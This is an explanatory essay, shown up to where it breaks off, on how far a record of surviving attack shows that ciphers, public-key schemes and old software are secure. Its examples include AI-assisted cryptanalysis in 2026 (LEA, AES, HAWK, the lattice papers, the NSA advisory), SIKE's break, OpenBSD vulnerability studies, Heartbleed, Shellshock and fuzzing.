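The model made larger gains on less famous ciphers. LEA, a cipher for small devices, has 24 rounds. The best earlier attack on 13 rounds needed 2^98 pairs of messages and 2^86 operations. Anthropic reported a 13-round attack that needs fewer than 2^30 messages and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. The model also found a practical attack on six of Serpent's 32 rounds. Published attacks on six rounds had needed more than 2^70 pairs of messages and 2^90 decryptions. On the cipher Salsa20 and the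 hash functions Poseidon and SHA-1, the model gained less than a factor of ten.

In July Anthropic had yet to publish its full LEA results, but its researchers could check the attack by choosing a random key and confirming that the attack recovered it. The LEA attack is more worrying than the one on AES for someone judging a cipher by its record. LEA is part of an international standard and had held up well in reduced-round tests, yet the number of messages needed to attack 13 rounds fell by 68 bits. The time needed for the AES attack fell by 8 to 10 bits, and the number of messages did not change. The difference probably reflects how thoroughly people had studied each cipher before. If so, the margin of a moderately studied cipher is much less certain than the margin of AES, even when the published figures are similar.

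None of these attacks covers a full cipher. They reach 13 of LEA's 24 rounds and seven of AES-128's ten. Later in the year, researchers at Meta used AI to extend a statistical test of another cipher from two rounds to four, and they too found no weakness in the full version, according to EconoTimes' *Meta AI research extends tests of weakened AEGIS-128L cipher* (2026).

Reduced-round versions also let defenders track attackers' progress, because a cipher with an adjustable number of rounds provides a series of tests that get gradually harder. CryptanalysisBench, which Anthropic built with academics, works partly in this way. *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces its description, which lists 191 tasks in six families, including algorithms that people have already broken, scaled-down versions of unbroken ones, and some in daily use. If models start to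 gain a round a year on ciphers like AES, the benchmark should show it well before they reach the tenth round.

### Do symmetric ciphers lack structure?

Many cryptographers thought the AES result changed little. Matthew Green, writing on his blog Cryptography Engineering, called it a modest constant-factor improvement. He described symmetric ciphers as "very messy and robust", and compared designing one to dragging a tractor into quicksand and burying it under cement, where even a great deal of machine intelligence probably won't get it out. Public-key systems worried him more because they need a mathematical object that is easy to compute with in one direction and hard in the other, with a hidden shortcut for the owner of the key, and people have found only a handful of these. He thought AI might eventually make real progress on symmetric ciphers with entirely new techniques, but he hadn't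 yet seen any sign of the necessary insight.

Aumasson (2026), in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, went further and was confident that AI models would not break any established scheme. One of his reasons was that symmetric ciphers have no mathematical structure to exploit. BLAKE3, for example, is a long sequence of additions, bit rotations and XORs (an operation that compares two strings of bits and marks where they differ). The additions disrupt any pattern the XORs would preserve, and vice versa. He also argued that these designs are "time- and battle-tested" after thousands of hours of mostly unsuccessful and unpublished attacks.

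The argument that a cipher has no exploitable structure is just as strong when attackers become stronger, because a cipher that truly has no such structure gives no attacker anything to exploit. The hours of failed attacks, however, are little evidence against deep flaws, because the people who made them were weaker than the new attackers. A buyer would therefore like to rely as much as possible on the argument from structure and as little as possible on the record of failed attacks.

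The argument from structure depends partly on the record. Aumasson writes that BLAKE3 can be described only as its long sequence of operations, but cryptographers know only that nobody has found another description. Designers do try to remove structure, and that has some value regardless of who attacks later. But if a cipher has a hidden pattern, it looks just as messy until someone sees the pattern. Diffie and Hellman's "quasi secure" ciphers would also look messy.

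Proofs help more, because they hold against attackers of any strength. The S-box of AES gives provable protection against differential cryptanalysis, and Aumasson mentions a 2025 proof that eight rounds of AES are close to ideal in how they spread differences between messages. These results cover one family of attacks. Aumasson thinks that family includes nearly everything that matters, since most other techniques are variants of it, and that AI is unlikely to discover an entirely new class. He may well be right, but his judgement is based on the ideas people have had so far. Academics in 1985 could have made a similar judgement without knowing about differential cryptanalysis.

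AES also has more structure than the general description suggests. Its designers defined the S-box by a short algebraic formula, partly so that nobody could suspect them of hiding a weakness in an arbitrary table. The 2026 attack exploits that formula, but it did little damage because the relation it uses disappears once a round has mixed the bytes together. This is roughly what one would expect from Green's picture of quicksand.

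However, lack of structure has not protected reduced-round versions especially well. LEA and ChaCha, which like BLAKE3 are built from additions, rotations and XORs, had the largest losses, of 68 to 90 bits. Poseidon, which Aumasson lists as an exception because it has algebraic structure, lost less than a factor of ten. These few cases can't settle the matter, and none involves a full cipher, but they suggest that lack of structure isn't a reliable sign that attackers will make slow progress.

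### Is the failure to do better more telling?

Aumasson suggested that the model's failure to find anything stronger against seven rounds of AES, let alone the full cipher, was perhaps more significant than the attack in Anthropic's work. This treats the work as a re-test of AES by a stronger attacker. The value of such a test depends on how likely it was to detect a serious flaw.

The model probably had little chance of finding a flaw in full AES, because the researcher asked it for an improvement on seven rounds and it spent about a week on that. Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 5 percent chance that full AES has a flaw that such a model could find with enough work. If a week spent searching for something else had a 5 percent chance of finding that flaw, the lack of a discovery should lower his estimate only to about 4.8 percent. If a long, direct attack on all ten rounds had a 50 percent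 chance of finding it, a failed attack would lower his estimate to 2.6 percent.

Aumasson's point is stronger for seven rounds. The model worked on that problem directly, and its results on LEA and HAWK show that it can find things experts have missed. By Mayo's standard, it is therefore a better tester than a model that had never broken anything. Its failure to reduce the 2^105 messages is some evidence that no easy reduction exists, though one model's failure in July 2026 is weak evidence of what its successors will be able to do.

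Anthropic drew the opposite lesson from the same events. In a year, its models had gone from being unable to analyse the most basic ciphers to finding flaws that experts had overlooked, and the company warned against assuming that they would stop improving. It was most concerned about the many ciphers that have received little study. That concern is compatible with Green's confidence in AES, and it matters more than that confidence to a buyer who uses an obscure cipher.

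### How large should a margin be?

In *Too Much Crypto*, Aumasson argued that most symmetric algorithms have more rounds than they need. Designers who enter a competition choose a high number because an attack on their algorithm would eliminate it. Once the algorithm becomes a standard, nobody lowers the number, even after years in which attacks have hardly advanced. The designers of the hash function SHA-3 increased its number of rounds from 18 to 24 during the competition because of an attack that would have taken 2^1024 operations. As of late 2025, practical attacks reached only five rounds.

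Aumasson's proposals, with the gains in speed he expected, were:

| Algorithm | Standard rounds | Proposed rounds | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES-128 | 10 | 9 | 1.1 times |
| AES-256 | 14 | 11 | 1.3 times |
| BLAKE2b | 12 | 8 | 1.5 times |
| ChaCha | 20 | 8 | 2.5 times |
| SHA-3 | 24 | 10 | 2.4 times |

He also thought that cryptographers worry about the wrong risk. The chance that a reader's computer has a remotely exploitable vulnerability is close to 1, and buying an exploit costs far less than performing 2^90 operations. He regarded attacks requiring more than about 2^100 operations as impossible, and larger numbers as only psychologically reassuring.

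The January 2020 version of his paper overstates the time needed for a hypothetical attack on AES-128 that takes 2^100 steps. He imagines an attacker with 10 billion processors that each try 10 billion keys a second. A one-in-a-million chance of success requires 2^80 trials, which he says would take more than twelve thousand years. At that speed they would take about twelve thousand seconds, or less than three and a half hours. No such machine exists, but by his own Bitcoin figure the miners of 2019 computed 2^80 hashes in about eleven hours. An attacker with millions of possible targets might accept a one-in-a-million chance against each, so 100 bits gives less protection than he suggested.

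Others have wanted larger margins. In 2009, after new attacks on AES that assumed an attacker could obtain messages encrypted under several related keys, Schneier proposed 16 rounds for AES-128 and 28 for AES-256. His rule was that a cipher should have two or three times as many rounds as people can break. By that rule, AES-128 should now have 14 to 21 rounds. Daniel Bernstein, who designed ChaCha, considers its eight-round version too risky.

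In 2025 Aumasson judged that his proposals for ciphers with fewer rounds had all passed the test of time. Nobody had found a significant attack on any of them in six years. But those years came before the AI results of 2026, so they are mostly evidence of resistance to the weaker attackers of that time. Attacks on seven rounds of ChaCha had also improved by 90 bits over the same period, and his version would have had a margin of only one round.

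The case for a large margin is strongest where the extra rounds take little time. Aumasson himself accepts that AES is so fast in hardware that removing a round brings no meaningful gain. Removing 12 rounds from ChaCha would more than double its speed, which may be a sensible trade for a program that needs random numbers for a simulation but seems a bad one for messages that have to stay secret for decades. Engineers can usually repair a software vulnerability within days of learning about it, but replacing a cipher takes years, and a new cipher doesn't protect messages that an eavesdropper has already recorded.

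Spare rounds also give users time to react. If someone publishes a credible attack on eight rounds of AES-128, users of the ten-round standard can start moving to AES-256 while they still have a margin of two rounds. Users of a nine-round version would have a margin of only one. This works as long as attacks advance a round or two at a time, as they have on AES, but it would not help against a new technique that broke all ten rounds at once.

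## Unproved assumptions behind public-key cryptography

Attacks on AES have advanced one round at a time, and the full cipher still has more rounds than they can break. A public-key system has no such margin. It depends on a hardness assumption, the belief that a certain mathematical problem takes too long to solve, and anyone who finds a fast solution can break every key. Nobody has proved such an assumption for any public-key system in use, so the main evidence is that capable people have looked for a fast solution and failed.

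### Where the proofs stop

RSA is secure only if factoring is hard. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes in a fraction of a second, but recovering the primes from their product by any published method would take far longer than a human lifetime.

For many public-key systems, cryptographers can prove that anyone able to break the system quickly could also solve a certain mathematical problem quickly (Hurst, 2026, *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*). Such a proof is called a reduction. Nobody knows for certain how hard the mathematical problem is. A reduction allows researchers to attack one problem instead of a hundred separate schemes, which makes failed attacks more informative, but one success could break all hundred.

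Proving that factoring is hard would settle the P versus NP question, a major open problem in mathematics, by showing that some problems with easily checked answers are hard to solve. Even a proof that P and NP differ would not be enough for cryptography, because a problem can be hard in its worst cases but easy for the keys that people generate.

The buyer therefore has to rely on the record of attempts to solve these problems. Matthew Green thinks too few people have studied them, even the old one behind RSA, for anyone to be certain that no good attacks remain. He is even less sure of newer families, such as those based on lattices and error-correcting codes, and he expects AI to make real progress there.

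### How one idea can remove the security

Designers choose a key length by working out how many operations the best known attack would need. Suppose it needs 2^128 and somebody finds an attack that needs only 2^64. Existing keys become unsafe, but if the number of operations still grows exponentially with key length, doubling the key length restores the original security.

An attack that requires work proportional to only the cube of the key length is much more damaging. Making the key a thousand times longer multiplies the attacker's work by a billion, which adds only about 30 bits of security. A key long enough to be safe would therefore be too unwieldy to use.

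In 1994 Peter Shor found a method of the second kind for quantum computers. It solves both the factoring problem behind RSA and the problem behind elliptic curves, two problems that cryptographers had regarded as separate foundations. Nobody has announced a quantum computer large enough to run it on real keys, but the method led NIST to ask cryptographers in 2016 for post-quantum systems, which are meant to withstand quantum computers too.

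### SIKE

SIKE, one of the candidates, let two computers agree on a secret key. Its security relied on the difficulty of finding a hidden map, called an isogeny, between two elliptic curves. David Jao and Luca De Feo proposed the underlying scheme in 2011, and a larger team submitted SIKE to NIST in 2017. It had unusually small keys and came through three rounds of review. NIST advanced it to a fourth in early July 2022.

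Before the end of that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven in Belgium published an attack that recovered a key for the smallest standard version in about an hour on a single processor core. The largest version took about 21 hours, so longer keys would not fix the scheme, and its designers accepted that it was insecure.

Researchers needed eleven years to find an attack that a computer could run in an hour. Castryck and Decru used a theorem that Ernst Kani had published in 1997, before those eleven years began. Few isogeny cryptographers knew that area of mathematics well, so they had all missed the same thing.

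The attack relied on extra information that SIKE's users published about their secret maps, and did not solve the general problem of finding an isogeny. Christophe Petit had shown in 2017 that this information weakened some variants of the scheme, though not SIKE itself. Other isogeny schemes that do not publish it survived. Years of failure to solve the general problem had therefore been poor evidence for SIKE's security, because SIKE depended on an easier problem. A buyer who hears that a problem has a long history should check that the scheme depends on exactly that problem.

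In July 2020 NIST had 15 candidates left after two rounds of review. By August 2022 people had broken at least two of them, SIKE and Rainbow, a signature scheme from 2005. Ward Beullens recovered a key for Rainbow's smallest version in about 53 hours on a laptop. Human attackers using ordinary methods had therefore broken about 13 percent of the candidates in two years. That is a reasonable starting estimate of the risk for a young public-key scheme that has passed expert review, before any allowance for stronger attackers.

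### HAWK

NIST asked for additional signature schemes in 2022, and HAWK was among those that reached the third round. Its security is based on lattices, which are regular patterns of points, like the corners of floor tiles but in hundreds of dimensions. To break it, an attacker has to work out how to turn one lattice to match another.

HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years when Anthropic gave it to Claude Mythos Preview. The model found, developed and verified a better attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The supervising researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly advised on project management. Several copies of the model worked in parallel, and after one rejected the key idea as infeasible, another found a way to make it work.

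For HAWK-256, a small version the designers had offered as a challenge, the expected number of operations needed to recover a key fell by a factor of 67 million, from 2^64 to 2^38, and the attack ran in a few hours. The security of HAWK-512, which is meant for real use, fell from 128 bits to at most 108. At the rate Bitcoin miners were computing hashes in 2019, 2^108 operations would still take more than 100,000 years.

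Nobody could have forged a real HAWK-512 signature with this attack. But according to Anthropic, the designers would have had to double the size of the keys to restore the original security, and HAWK's main attraction was its efficiency. Anthropic told the designers about the attack in June 2026 and published it in July, and they later withdrew the scheme from consideration.

Green thought the result was important because it needed no fundamentally new mathematics. The model had applied well-known tools more thoroughly than anyone else. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice would permit an attack, but they had not established whether an attacker could find such a symmetry in HAWK's lattice. The model showed that an attacker could.

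If Green is right, HAWK's flaw was closer to shallow than deep. A university can employ a young specialist for about a year on $100,000, so the field could have afforded the search. HAWK's clean record probably owed as much to how little anyone had worked on this question as to how hard it was. Finding such a flaw requires an attacker who will follow up every loose end in the literature, but it doesn't require unprecedented brilliance, and AI has made that kind of attacker much cheaper.

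### Other candidates that had never fallen

In August 2026 researchers described a workflow that had found faults in eight published cryptographic constructions. On 20 November MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, reported an unreleased model's results on CryptanalysisBench, which includes 135 publicly reviewed NIST competition schemes that had no known practical attack.

MiniMax's model produced the first practical breaks of several candidate schemes. It recovered the shared secret of LOCKER, a post-quantum candidate, in two seconds, and an equivalent secret key for ROLLO-I-128, which had reached NIST's second round, in about six. It also found pairs of texts with the same hash for two old hash-function candidates, Waterfall-256 and Blender-256. In more than a dozen other cases, it found unreported programming errors in the candidates' sample code rather than breaks of the schemes themselves.

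The four named schemes are about 3 percent of the 135, so a strong new attacker can break at least that share. It would be a mistake to apply that share to the systems that won the competitions, because NIST had already dropped all four schemes, and few people have a reason to keep attacking a scheme after it is dropped. "No known practical attack" is also a weak standard. Cryptographers already had a theoretical attack on Waterfall-256, for example, but had never carried it out.

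MiniMax's work on the underlying problems has more bearing on systems in use. Researchers publish small instances of these problems as open challenges to see how large an instance anyone can solve. The model solved dozens that no one else had solved, and it worked hundreds to tens of thousands of times as fast as the best earlier programs. That speedup amounts to a loss of roughly 7 to 16 bits of security. A system with a comfortable margin can tolerate this loss, provided the speedup does not grow with the size of the instance.

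### The lattice papers of November 2026

NIST's main post-quantum standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, both depend on lattice problems. To break them, an attacker has to solve a large set of equations in which each answer contains a small random error. School algebra would be enough if the answers were exact, but nobody knows a fast method that works with the errors.

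Both standards use structured lattices, which have a repeating algebraic pattern, so a short list of numbers can describe the whole lattice. This makes the keys much smaller. ML-KEM's smallest public key is 800 bytes, compared with about 9,600 for FrodoKEM, a similar system built on unstructured lattices. Cryptographers have long worried that an attacker might exploit the pattern.

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that does exploit it. Unreleased Claude models had produced the research. According to *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026), the company had shared drafts with the US government and independent cryptographers two weeks earlier. Some of those cryptographers belong to the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 specialists from universities and industry, which published an assessment on 30 November.

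CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) describes the attack's importance as asymptotic, meaning that it concerns how the number of operations grows with the size of the lattice. If an attack takes 2^n operations for a lattice of size n, doubling n from 256 to 512 raises the number from 2^256 to 2^512. If it takes n^(log n) operations, with logarithms to base 2, the same doubling raises the number only from 2^64 to 2^81. Computer scientists call this slower growth quasi-polynomial, and the new algorithm achieves it for certain structured lattices.

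The attack is nevertheless useless against the standards in use, because its exponent also contains a factor that grows with the rank, the number of structured components in the lattice. If that factor were 16, for example, the 2^64 above would become 2^1024. CIRG estimates that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations to break even the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Older attacks need vastly less computation and are still far from practical. Stronger versions of the standards raise the rank and keep n at 256, so they avoid the growth in n that favours the attacker.

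Before the paper came out, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* that cryptographers could no longer regard these structured problems as hard for quantum computers, although he expected the attack to be impractical. After reading the paper, he added a note, quoted in Tsai's (2026) *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*. He wrote that the most important new information was how the required computation depends on rank, and he thought the effect on encryption might depend strongly on whether anyone could improve that dependence. Ryan (2026) bluntly told users in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the algorithms do not break lattice-based cryptography.

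Views differ more on what comes next. Anthropic tested the method and concluded that it could not become a real-world threat, but still lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices. CIRG expects the attack to improve in the near future and doesn't say whether the improvements will make real systems less costly to break. CIRG's caution seems right, because Anthropic's conclusion rests largely on its failure to improve the attack only days after publication, and the history of RSA-129 shows how far attack methods can improve.

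CIRG still recommends moving to the new standards, because a much smaller quantum computer would be enough to break the systems they replace. It advises users to choose the highest security level that is practical for them and to be ready to switch schemes.

### Support for unstructured lattices

The same papers raised confidence in unstructured lattices. Anthropic found no better quantum attack on them, and no better attack using ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system. Other papers in the collection strengthened the theory behind unstructured systems. CIRG called these results meaningful evidence in favour of unstructured systems.

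The theoretical results are the more durable part of that evidence because a theorem holds no matter who attacks later. The failed search was a re-test by an attacker that had just succeeded against a closely related problem. Its value as evidence depends on how long the models searched and what they tried, so CIRG asked AI companies to report these details.

A claimed attack in 2024 showed how little evidence people had for the security of lattice cryptography beyond its record of surviving attack. On 10 April, Chen (2024), in *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems*, announced a quantum algorithm that would have solved important problems on all lattices, including unstructured ones, in polynomial time. Schneier (2024), in *New Lattice Cryptanalytic Technique*, was suspicious of the claim but not surprised by it, because he thought lattice systems had received nowhere near enough analysis.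 Eight days after the announcement, two researchers independently found an error that invalidated the claim, and Chen could not fix it.

During those eight days, nobody could refute Chen's claim by citing a proof that lattice problems are hard, because no such proof existed. Critics had to find the mistake in the algorithm. Physicists, by contrast, can reject a claimed perpetual-motion machine without inspecting it.

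### The announcements of 2 to 5 December

On 2 December 2026, two days after the lattice papers, the NSA advised owners, operators and vendors of US national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. Its new reason was that leading AI companies had told the government about new findings that affect the security of some cryptography now in use. The NSA also warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information to read later.

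The same day, in a calmer statement issued jointly with the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House's national cyber director, the NSA wrote that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI, backed the call to move quickly. Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptographer at Florida Atlantic University, told Paoletto (2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*) that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare".

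Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes a news report that British officials confirmed that there was an undisclosed discovery and also saw no immediate threat. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre gave less hurried advice, referring organisations to the timetable it published in 2025, under which they should finish the most important work by the start of 2031.

On 3 December NIST (2026) announced that it had assessed the research reported by Anthropic and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It told organisations to accelerate their plans aggressively. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, pointed out that NIST's statement of confidence appeared to concern the published lattice papers and did not address the private disclosures.

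On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. Both companies brought forward the migration of their own systems by several years, to the first half of 2027.

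The agencies and companies have not named the affected algorithms or disclosed how much security those algorithms have lost or what resources an attack would require. The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and have restricted access to the findings. The joint statement does not specify whether the two companies found the same weaknesses.

The affected systems therefore still had a clean record in the published literature on 5 December. A buyer who waited for a published break would have had no reason to act, although at least two companies and several governments knew of a problem. The same gap in the survival formula misled Enigma's users, but this time the people who knew issued a warning.

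### Two readings of one advisory

The NSA advisory lists the algorithms operators should look for in their systems and the ones they can use as a stopgap. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) concluded from these lists that 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much of the web, are probably broken or much weaker than people had thought.

Hurst was less confident about what the same lists show. The NSA's earlier guidance had already specified the larger curve and the RSA key lengths that the advisory accepts, so he would expect them on the lists with or without a new attack. He thinks the lists are about as likely under either explanation, so they would be weak evidence for Valsorda's. Matishak and Martin add that none of the algorithms on the search list had NSA approval for use in national security systems, and that the guidance does not describe them as broken or weakened.

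Both readings are inferences from a government document, and Hurst writes that the public wording cannot show which is right. He suspects the government is acting urgently simply because AI is getting better at mathematics and officials know how slowly the government replaces its own systems. US agencies had until December 2009 to add digital signatures to the system that looks up internet addresses, but almost seventeen years later NIST could still find federal domains without them.

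The two men agree that anyone whose traffic has to stay secret for years should start protecting it with ML-KEM now. A buyer can follow this advice without knowing which algorithm is weak. Replacing signatures will take longer.

### What had decades of survival shown?

Defending their research in a joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". The principle is sound, but the same statement reports weaknesses in systems that people trusted because they had survived such attempts. The systems had not deteriorated. RSA dates from 1977 and elliptic-curve cryptography from 1985, and the mathematics behind them has not changed since.

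Those decades did show that people working in the open, with the ideas of their time, had not found a fast attack. That record kept most of the weaker proposals out of use and allowed people to send many messages whose secrecy no longer matters. It was much weaker evidence about secret attackers. Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses, and notes that only people with access to classified information can answer. The question is fair, given that IBM and the NSA kept a major technique secret for about sixteen years in the DES episode.

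The decades without a break are also less impressive when measured by the work spent looking for one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that specialists have put a total of 200 years of work into a problem since the 1980s. A buyer initially thought there was a 20 percent chance that a fast solution exists, and that if it does, each year of specialist work has a 0.1 percent chance of finding it. The specialists' failure should lower his estimate that one exists only to 17 percent. If AI models now do the equivalent of 1,000 years of specialist work in a single year, the chance that they find a solution in that year is about 11 percent, so the previous forty years without a break are weak evidence that the problem will survive it.

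From the early 1990s until at least 2025, nobody published a fundamentally faster way for ordinary computers to factor large numbers than the number field sieve. Researchers might have been close to the best possible method or might have run out of ideas, and the record would look the same either way. Attacks on seven-round AES had also gone thirteen years without improvement before a model improved them in about a week.

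Computer scientists recently learned the same lesson about a much broader assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi formulated it around 1999, and it holds that a standard logic problem takes exponential time to solve in its worst cases. Many results in the theory of algorithms depend on it, and people believed it mainly because nobody had found a fundamentally faster method. OpenAI has now refuted it, and CIRG mentions that the refutation has already led to attacks on structured lattices by ordinary computers, though these run only slightly faster than exponential time.

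Breaking a hardness assumption can also expose messages sent before the break. If an attacker learns to forge signatures, the owner can replace the keys and stop accepting old signatures, so most of the harm happens before then. But new keys don't protect encrypted messages that an eavesdropper has already recorded. Someone who sent a medical file in 2015 that must stay private until 2060 was relying on every attacker failing for 45 years, but could judge the encryption only against attacks known by 2015.

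## Old software and newly found vulnerabilities

Unlike a mathematical problem, software changes while people work on attacking it. Programmers can repair reported vulnerabilities, so a program that has been under attack for years may have fewer flaws than it started with. But they also add code, which brings new flaws, so an old program gets safer only if they remove flaws faster than they introduce them. Even then, if people have been finding only the easy flaws, stronger attackers may find harder ones.

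### OpenBSD from 1998 to 2005

OpenBSD is a free operating system whose developers have long put security first. In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter asked whether its security improves with age. They tracked the system for seven and a half years, from version 2.3 (May 1998) through fourteen later versions. For each of the 140 vulnerabilities found in that time, they searched old copies of the source code to learn when the flaw first appeared and when the developers fixed it.

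Of the 140 vulnerabilities, 87 (62 percent) were already in the code in May 1998. Ozment and Schechter call these foundational. They probably made up the majority because most of the code was old. At least 61 percent of the lines in the last version had not changed since the first.

People reported 58 foundational vulnerabilities in the first half of the study and 28 in the second. Ozment and Schechter also tried seven statistical models of how software improves as people remove its faults, and one fitted the data acceptably. By its estimate, people found a foundational vulnerability about every 20 days at the start of the study and about every 42 days at the end. They had found 68 percent of them by late 2005, again by the model's estimate, leaving about 42 in the code.

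Rescorla was less optimistic in the earlier paper *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, where he could not rule out that people keep finding vulnerabilities in a piece of software at a constant rate for long periods. Of the four operating systems he studied, only one showed a decline, and he had doubts about that one. Ozment and Schechter chose OpenBSD partly because its developers worked so hard at removing flaws. OpenBSD did improve, but that doesn't tell us much about less careful projects. If it had not improved, they presumably would not have either. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, later extended the study to 2020 and added the Firefox browser. OpenBSD and Firefox both became less vulnerable with time, although newer developers did not necessarily write more secure code than their predecessors.

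The weak point of this analysis is that it does not account for search effort. Ozment and Schechter note that vulnerability reports do not record how many people were looking, for how long, or how skilled they were. A falling rate of reports could mean that few flaws remain, or that the searchers lost interest. The estimate of 42 remaining flaws covers only those that people like the searchers of 2005 would eventually have found. Flaws too deep for those searchers to find would have left no trace in the data.

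### The honeymoon effect and the lifetimes of flaws

New software often goes for a while before anyone finds a vulnerability in it. Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010) called this period the honeymoon in *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, a study of how long after a program's release its first few vulnerabilities are discovered. They found that the length of the honeymoon depends mainly on how familiar attackers are with the system. Across a decade of data on open-source and closed-source software, circumstances outside the program affected the rate of discovery much more than the program's quality did. Reused code shortened the honeymoon because attackers had already had years to study it.

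If no one finds a vulnerability in a new program during its first year, that is mostly because attackers are still learning the code. This is consistent with the OpenBSD result, because Clark and colleagues looked at the first few discoveries after a release, whereas Ozment and Schechter spent years following code that was already old. The rate of discovery could easily rise while attackers are learning and fall later as developers fix the vulnerabilities. An AI model can read a large program in hours, so the honeymoon before the first discovery will probably get much shorter.

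Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, measured the lifetimes of vulnerabilities in 11 free software projects. On average, a vulnerability stayed in the code for four years before someone found and fixed it. The average was about two years for Chromium, the browser that Google Chrome is based on, and about seven for OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the web's traffic. The zero-day exploits that RAND studied stayed publicly unknown for an average of almost seven years after someone privately discovered them.

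Sixteen-year-old code may still contain many flaws even when the average lifetime of a flaw is four years. The average includes only flaws that somebody has found, and some flaws are harder to find than others. If every flaw had the same constant chance of discovery each year, an average lifetime of four years would mean that only one flaw in 55 lasted 16 years and about one in 850 lasted 27. A strong new searcher who finds many very old flaws will raise the average lifetime, even though the software becomes safer as a result.

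### Heartbleed, Shellshock and the "many eyes" claim

Anyone can read the source code of free software, and many people have thought that this makes it safer. The programmer Eric Raymond gave the best-known version of this argument in the late 1990s: "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". He named it Linus's law, after Linus Torvalds, who started Linux.

Two flaws disclosed in 2014 showed that widely used software can contain serious vulnerabilities for years before they become publicly known. Heartbleed, in OpenSSL, let an attacker read pieces of a server's memory, which could include passwords and secret keys. It had been in released versions for about two years. A large part of the web relied on OpenSSL, but the project had one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations. Shellshock, a flaw in Bash, a program that runs typed commands on most Unix-like computers,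 could let attackers run their own commands on some servers. It dated from 1989. Within days of the announcement, researchers examining the same part of Bash found several related flaws that had also been there for years.

Raymond's defenders can fairly reply that hardly anyone was looking. Permission to read code is no evidence that people have read it, and most of those who downloaded Bash over 25 years never opened its source. But this reply makes Linus's law very hard to refute, because it can be made about any flaw that lasts a long time. The buyer needs to know how many competent people have searched the part of the program he depends on. Shellshock suggests that this number can stay close to zero for 25 years and then rise to several hundred in an afternoon.

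### Fuzzing as an earlier jump

Old software faced a jump in attacker strength well before AI. In 1988, Barton Miller of the University of Wisconsin was using a computer over a telephone line during a storm, and noise on the line kept crashing his programs. He then had students feed random characters to standard Unix programs. Between a quarter and a third of the programs crashed or froze, though people had used many of them every day for years. Ordinary users rarely type random characters, so those years of use had hardly tested how the programs handled them.

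This was the beginning of fuzzing. Later fuzzers became much more efficient by tracking which parts of a program each input reached, then keeping and further altering the inputs that reached new parts. Codenomicon, a fuzzing company, was one of the two groups that independently found Heartbleed. Google started a free fuzzing service for open-source projects in 2016, and by 2023 it had helped them find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities.

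FFmpeg, which many programs use to play and convert video, is an early example of long-used software in which a new search found many flaws. Video files are complicated and often come from strangers, so a flaw in the code that reads them is useful to an attacker. In *FFmpeg and a thousand fixes*, Google's Jurczyk and Coldwind (2014) describe a large fuzzing effort that had by then led to about a thousand fixes. Before that, someone could have cited FFmpeg's years of heavy use as a reason to trust it.

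### Estimating what a fuzzer has missed

When a fuzzer stops finding anything new, its owner has to decide whether to keep paying for it. In *STADS* (2018), software testing researcher Marcel Böhme proposed that testers borrow a method from ecology. A biologist who has caught a thousand butterflies can estimate the chance that the next one will belong to a species she hasn't seen by dividing the number of species she has caught exactly once by a thousand. Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked out the formula at Bletchley Park while breaking Enigma.

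This works because any butterfly in the collection could have been the last one caught, and it would have been a new species only if it is the sole specimen of its kind. The share of sole specimens in the collection is therefore a reasonable guess at the chance that the next catch is a new species.

In software testing, flaws are the species and test inputs are the catches. Suppose a fuzzer has run 100 million inputs and exposed 12 flaws, nine of them many times and three only once. The chance that the next input exposes a thirteenth flaw is then about three in 100 million. At a thousand inputs a second, the owner should expect to wait about nine hours for it. If the fuzzer runs 900 million more inputs and finds no new flaws, but triggers two of the three rare ones again, only one flaw has been seen just once in a billion inputs. The estimate falls to one in a billion, or a wait of nearly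 twelve days. In practice flaws are too rare for this to work well, so testers can count something more common, such as the different paths that inputs take through the program.

This gives the owner a measured chance of further discovery, which few records of surviving attack can offer. But it is only the chance that the next input from this fuzzer exposes something new. Likewise, if the biologist only goes out by day, she can't use the butterflies she finds to learn about moths. Even a change in how the same fuzzer chooses its inputs can bias the estimate, a problem Böhme and others have tried to correct.

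Böhme and Brandon Falk later found that, in a given time, each additional batch of flaws of the same size requires the tester to multiply the number of machines. Ten times the computing power may find a few more flaws, and the next tenfold increase only a few more again. When a company has run a fuzzer until it hardly finds anything, it has learned that more of the same fuzzing would find little. The program may still contain many flaws that a different kind of searcher could find easily.

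### The old flaws of 2026

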